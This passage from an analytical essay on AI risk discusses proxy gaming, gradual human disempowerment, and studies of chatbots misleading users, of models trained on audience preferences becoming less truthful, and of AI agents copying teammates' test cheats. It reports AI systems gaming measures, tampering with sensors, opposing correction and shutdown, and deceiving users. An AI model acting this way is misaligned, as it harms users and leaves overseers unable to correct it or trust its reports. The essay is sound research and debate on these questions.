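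Christiano mainly replies that people won't have the knowledge this requires. In the model, people can't write all their values into the proxy, but they see the true state of the world at every check, which they can't do in Part I. Suppose the video site's owner learns about well-being only from a survey, and the robot finds a way to keep the survey reading at 8. When revenue reaches 9.5, the owner sees a total of 17.5 and lets the robot continue, although the true total has fallen to 12.62. (Someone who knew the exact resource limit could tell that these figures were impossible, but nobody knows such a limit for a real society.) The 2021 story also breaks the other conditions, since its economy changes too fast for people to follow and the machines eventually seize the sensors.

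Neth makes much the same criticism of the guarantee without relying on a story about the future. To follow the recipe, people would have to know how much each attribute matters in each state, and if they knew that, it isn't clear why they would need a proxy.

Neth also considers a less demanding strategy, which he calls chill optimisation. People pursue the best proxy they have, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and look for a better one. They need to know whether utility is rising or falling, but they don't need to measure it. He finds the strategy plausible for public policy, and it is close to what the objection to Part I describes. He adds that the harm may come late, that people may struggle to tell whether the proxy or something else caused it, and that an AI system may resist being switched off.

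Christiano therefore has to claim not just that people can't measure what they value, but that they will lose even a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse, or get it too late to act. The 2021 story relies largely on the second possibility, since life in it seems to keep improving until the end. People in the story do know that they understand less and less of the world, and many find this frightening. They could still shut down the automated economy at that point, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

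### How users rated the conversations

Some evidence on whether people can tell when an AI system is serving them badly comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for exchanges that might lead users to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that wasn't really their own, or act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people asked about personal matters such as relationships.

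Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. A company that trained its chatbot on ratings alone would therefore make such conversations more likely, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-4o. When the harm seemed to have actually happened, ratings depended on its type. They fell below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or taken on a judgment that wasn't theirs, and some of these users expressed regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably.

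The regret supports the objection, since people who noticed the harm rated the conversation lower. The users with false beliefs fit Christiano's argument better, because to notice the harm they would have needed the accurate beliefs they lacked. Neither result is strong evidence about whether a whole society would make the same mistake. The study covers one company's product, the ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and Sharma and colleagues could usually identify only the potential for harm. A society also has researchers, journalists and courts that don't depend on user ratings, and in this case the company's own researchers found the problem. But they needed an AI model to sort the conversations, because nobody could have read all 1.5 million.

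## Gradual disempowerment: when noticing is not enough

People can see a failure clearly and still leave it uncorrected. Clarke made this case in 2020, proposing five factors that could keep the society in Part I from getting back on course:

1. A company or police department that gives up its AI falls behind those that keep it, so each one keeps it even if all of them would be better off with less.
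2. People who profit from the proxies, such as the head of a firm that uses AI to maximise profit, lobby against limits.
3. Every measurable indicator is rising, so people honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong.
4. Society comes to depend on the systems, and people stop learning the skills they would need to replace them.
5. The AI systems oppose correction, because it would lower their scores.

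Clarke expected competition, lobbying and disagreement to delay correction, and expected dependence and opposition to make the loss permanent. One of Clarke's examples of dependence is farming, which arguably made life worse for thousands of years, but farming communities had grown too large to go back to hunting and gathering.

The closest parallel Clarke found is the colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe gained by selling land to the British for guns and metal tools, and the Musket Wars devastated tribes that had no guns. Trade made Māori better off at first. But the British paid very little for the land, and once they were established they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war. A tribe that saw where the trade was leading still couldn't safely refuse it while its neighbours were arming. Shah found the analogy surprisingly good. But unlike the systems in Part I, which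 pursue proxies that people gave them, the British had their own aims from the start.

### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions have always needed people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society where it didn't hold.

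Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and for over a century about 60 percent of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse orders.

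Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. AI that does nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply would leave workers few other tasks to move to. Companies that insist on human decisions would lose to faster competitors, and governments would fear falling behind each other. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence this way without any AI system trying to take it from them.

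### From wages to political weight

A made-up example shows how one loss leads to another. A country has a total income of 1,000, of which 600 is wages and 400 is profit. The government taxes both at 30 percent, so it collects 300, including 180 from wages. Then AI takes over most of the work. Total income doubles to 2,000, but wages fall to 100. At the same tax rate, the government now collects 600, twice as much as before, but only 30 of it comes from wages. The share of its revenue that depends on its citizens' work has fallen from 60 percent to 5 percent.

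A general strike or a collapse of the schools would have cost the government most of its income in the first economy, but little in the second. Kulveit and colleagues compare the second economy to rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources and so can be less responsive to their citizens. Oil revenue doesn't always have this effect. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, though it also still needs its people to work.

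The obvious correction is for the government to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, which the made-up government could easily afford. But its citizens would then live on money that it could withhold, while it needed little from them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because redistribution makes up for the economic loss by making citizens rely more on the state, at the same time as the state loses a reason to care what they want.

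The other routes to correction weaken at the same time. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A government with automated police and soldiers has less to fear from protests and no longer depends on officers who might refuse to break them up.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are richer than today but have little say over what the economy does. In a more extreme outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. The researchers write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

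The milder outcome looks much like Part I. Anyone who holds back loses out to competitors, and prosperity makes the loss hard to see. But in Part I the measures mislead people, while gradual disempowerment can happen without any hidden gaming of measures. It could happen even if a statistics office accurately reported every year that labour's share of income had fallen again, and every AI system did what its operators asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that solving intent alignment wouldn't be enough, though most of their critics disagree.

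### Would people with good AI reverse the damage?

Shulman had already given a reason for doubt in 2019, when he predicted that people would use fairly well-aligned AI to improve alignment and undo the harm. He also predicted that people who had lost the power to do this would go on to lose nearly all control, so he expected one extreme or the other. The exception he could imagine was AI systems taking over some countries, such as the United States and China, while Japan's AI remained under human control. Shah's expectation that AI would strengthen human reasoning is also a reason to expect recovery.

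*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the 2025 paper, takes Shulman's argument further. It argues that gradual disempowerment would take years, during which people could put millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If the systems were aligned enough to make progress, that progress would build on itself, but if they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. The notes allow that an intermediate state might persist, but conclude that a slow problem could mostly wait until people could see it and use AI to respond.

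These arguments are strongest where people lack knowledge, and weaker where people already know what is wrong but have reasons not to act. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter doubted that AI advisers would give people wisdom they lacked. Hugo Chávez could have asked the best economists about price controls, and either didn't ask or didn't listen. People may also prefer an AI that tells them what they want to hear, as the users who liked OpenAI's flattering update did.

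### Shareholders and kings

Another objection is that humans as a whole would still have income after losing their wages. Unless AI can own property, all the profit from companies and AI systems goes to their human owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that the more likely danger is extreme concentration of power among a few owners and officials. The critic guessed that all humans losing power even though alignment was solved was about a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Perhaps a few dozen people would control the leading governments and AI companies, and with truthful AI to warn them, they would seem to have little reason to compete so hard that they lost control themselves.

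The paper's defenders answered that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A pensioner who loses her pension may starve because, unlike a worker who loses her savings, she can't earn more. They also argued that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has little say in how the money is spent. Another reader objected that English kings hadn't lost their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen. The history seems right, and it makes the precedent look more like a violent takeover than a slow drift, but it doesn't affect the narrower point that people can own something in name without really controlling it.

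A different critic named three conditions that would make complete disempowerment unlikely: developers can prevent AI systems from lying and tampering with measurements, AI doesn't get strong property rights before people can trust it, and there is no world war. One of the paper's authors replied that people could lose a great deal of influence even if none of these conditions fully failed, though he expected the one on property rights to fail first. The critic still wanted a believable story of how the shareholders lose their purchasing power and why no politician wins by promising to feed people instead of building more AI.

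The notes include an attempt at such a story. About twenty AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and anyone who wants to keep up has to use systems that serve their owners imperfectly. People adopt beliefs that justify this and choose AI systems that don't challenge them. Governments do the same, and those who see the problem can't agree on a deal. The critic found this story coherent and more convincing than expected, but still thought cultural change on that scale was unlikely.

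The long-run effect of keeping people in charge depends largely on whether it sets a company back once or slows its growth every year. Suppose two equally rich companies compete and one of them insists on human control. If it loses a fifth of its resources once and then grows as fast as its rival, it permanently holds 44 percent of their combined resources. If instead it grows 25 percent a year while its rival grows 30 percent, its share falls to 40 percent after ten years and 12 percent after fifty. The paper's critics tend to expect a one-time loss, because a well-aligned AI could compete as hard as any other and hand the proceeds to its owners later. Its defenders expect the losses to continue, because a company that stops to check its AI will keep falling behind one that doesn't.

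### Resistance and slow institutions

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. In these scenarios, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which he finds implausible. People also react to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of AI could likewise produce mass movements or open conflict well before AI systems can do what people fear.

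This is a fair criticism of the 2025 paper, which says much more about why resistance would fail than about what form it would take. But conflict doesn't necessarily lead to correction. Jedlička himself expects conflict to produce sudden shifts as well as reversals, and a frightened government might automate its army faster.

Voters also have more orderly options. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. They could, for instance, ban it from critical sectors or let AI-run companies grow only as they earn a record of trustworthiness. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep the vote but expect it to count for less, so it is important to use it early. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence at some point from permanently losing any realistic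 means of getting it back. An ignored electorate is evidence that people have little influence, and they have recovered from that before.

How long voters have depends partly on how quickly organisations adopt AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. If so, wages and tax revenue would erode more slowly than the technology alone would allow. They also call for institutional reform, so they aren't assuming that existing institutions will be adequate.

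But people could lose some influence before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the assistants distort the team's values but make it more productive, the team can still win, and more of the economy's work will reflect values that people wouldn't have chosen on their own.

### Do competitors correct one another?

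The debate over Hanson's argument left open the possibility that competition would limit what AI agents can take for themselves. Whether competition also keeps them honest depends on what customers and voters can check. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another AI model played an audience of 20 different people, who compared two messages at a time and picked one.

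El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In one version, which they call text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. A separate AI model checked messages from before and after training for misrepresentation of the product, in sales, and for disinformation, in the other two tasks. These are the results for text feedback:

| Model and task | Contests won against its untrained version | Faulty messages before | Faulty messages after |
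|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Faulty messages became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. But winning more often didn't always go with more faulty messages. Llama's social media posts won more often while containing less disinformation, and Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales. Most messages passed the check throughout. El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, so the gain wasn't limited to the simulated audience.

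The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't check their accuracy or reward it. Real markets have product reviews, returns, lawsuits and rivals who can expose a false claim, all of which El and Zou's simulation lacked. The simulation therefore supports the worry about competition mainly for claims that customers can't verify even with these safeguards.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what AI agents do when they can see one another cheat. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and 7 percent of its agents cheated when working alone.

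In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. When the record showed a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped, but it didn't solve the problem. In one experiment an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record as working examples, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat there still cheated.

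Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they came early. When the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, a warning in the team's chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after such a warning, but 82 percent did when the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted. Behavior also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

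Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task contained a test that honest work couldn't pass. The results therefore don't show how often cheating would start or spread in ordinary use. The agents were also teammates, with nothing to gain by exposing one another. A rival company's AI might have a strong reason to report a cheat, or to copy it before anyone else did.
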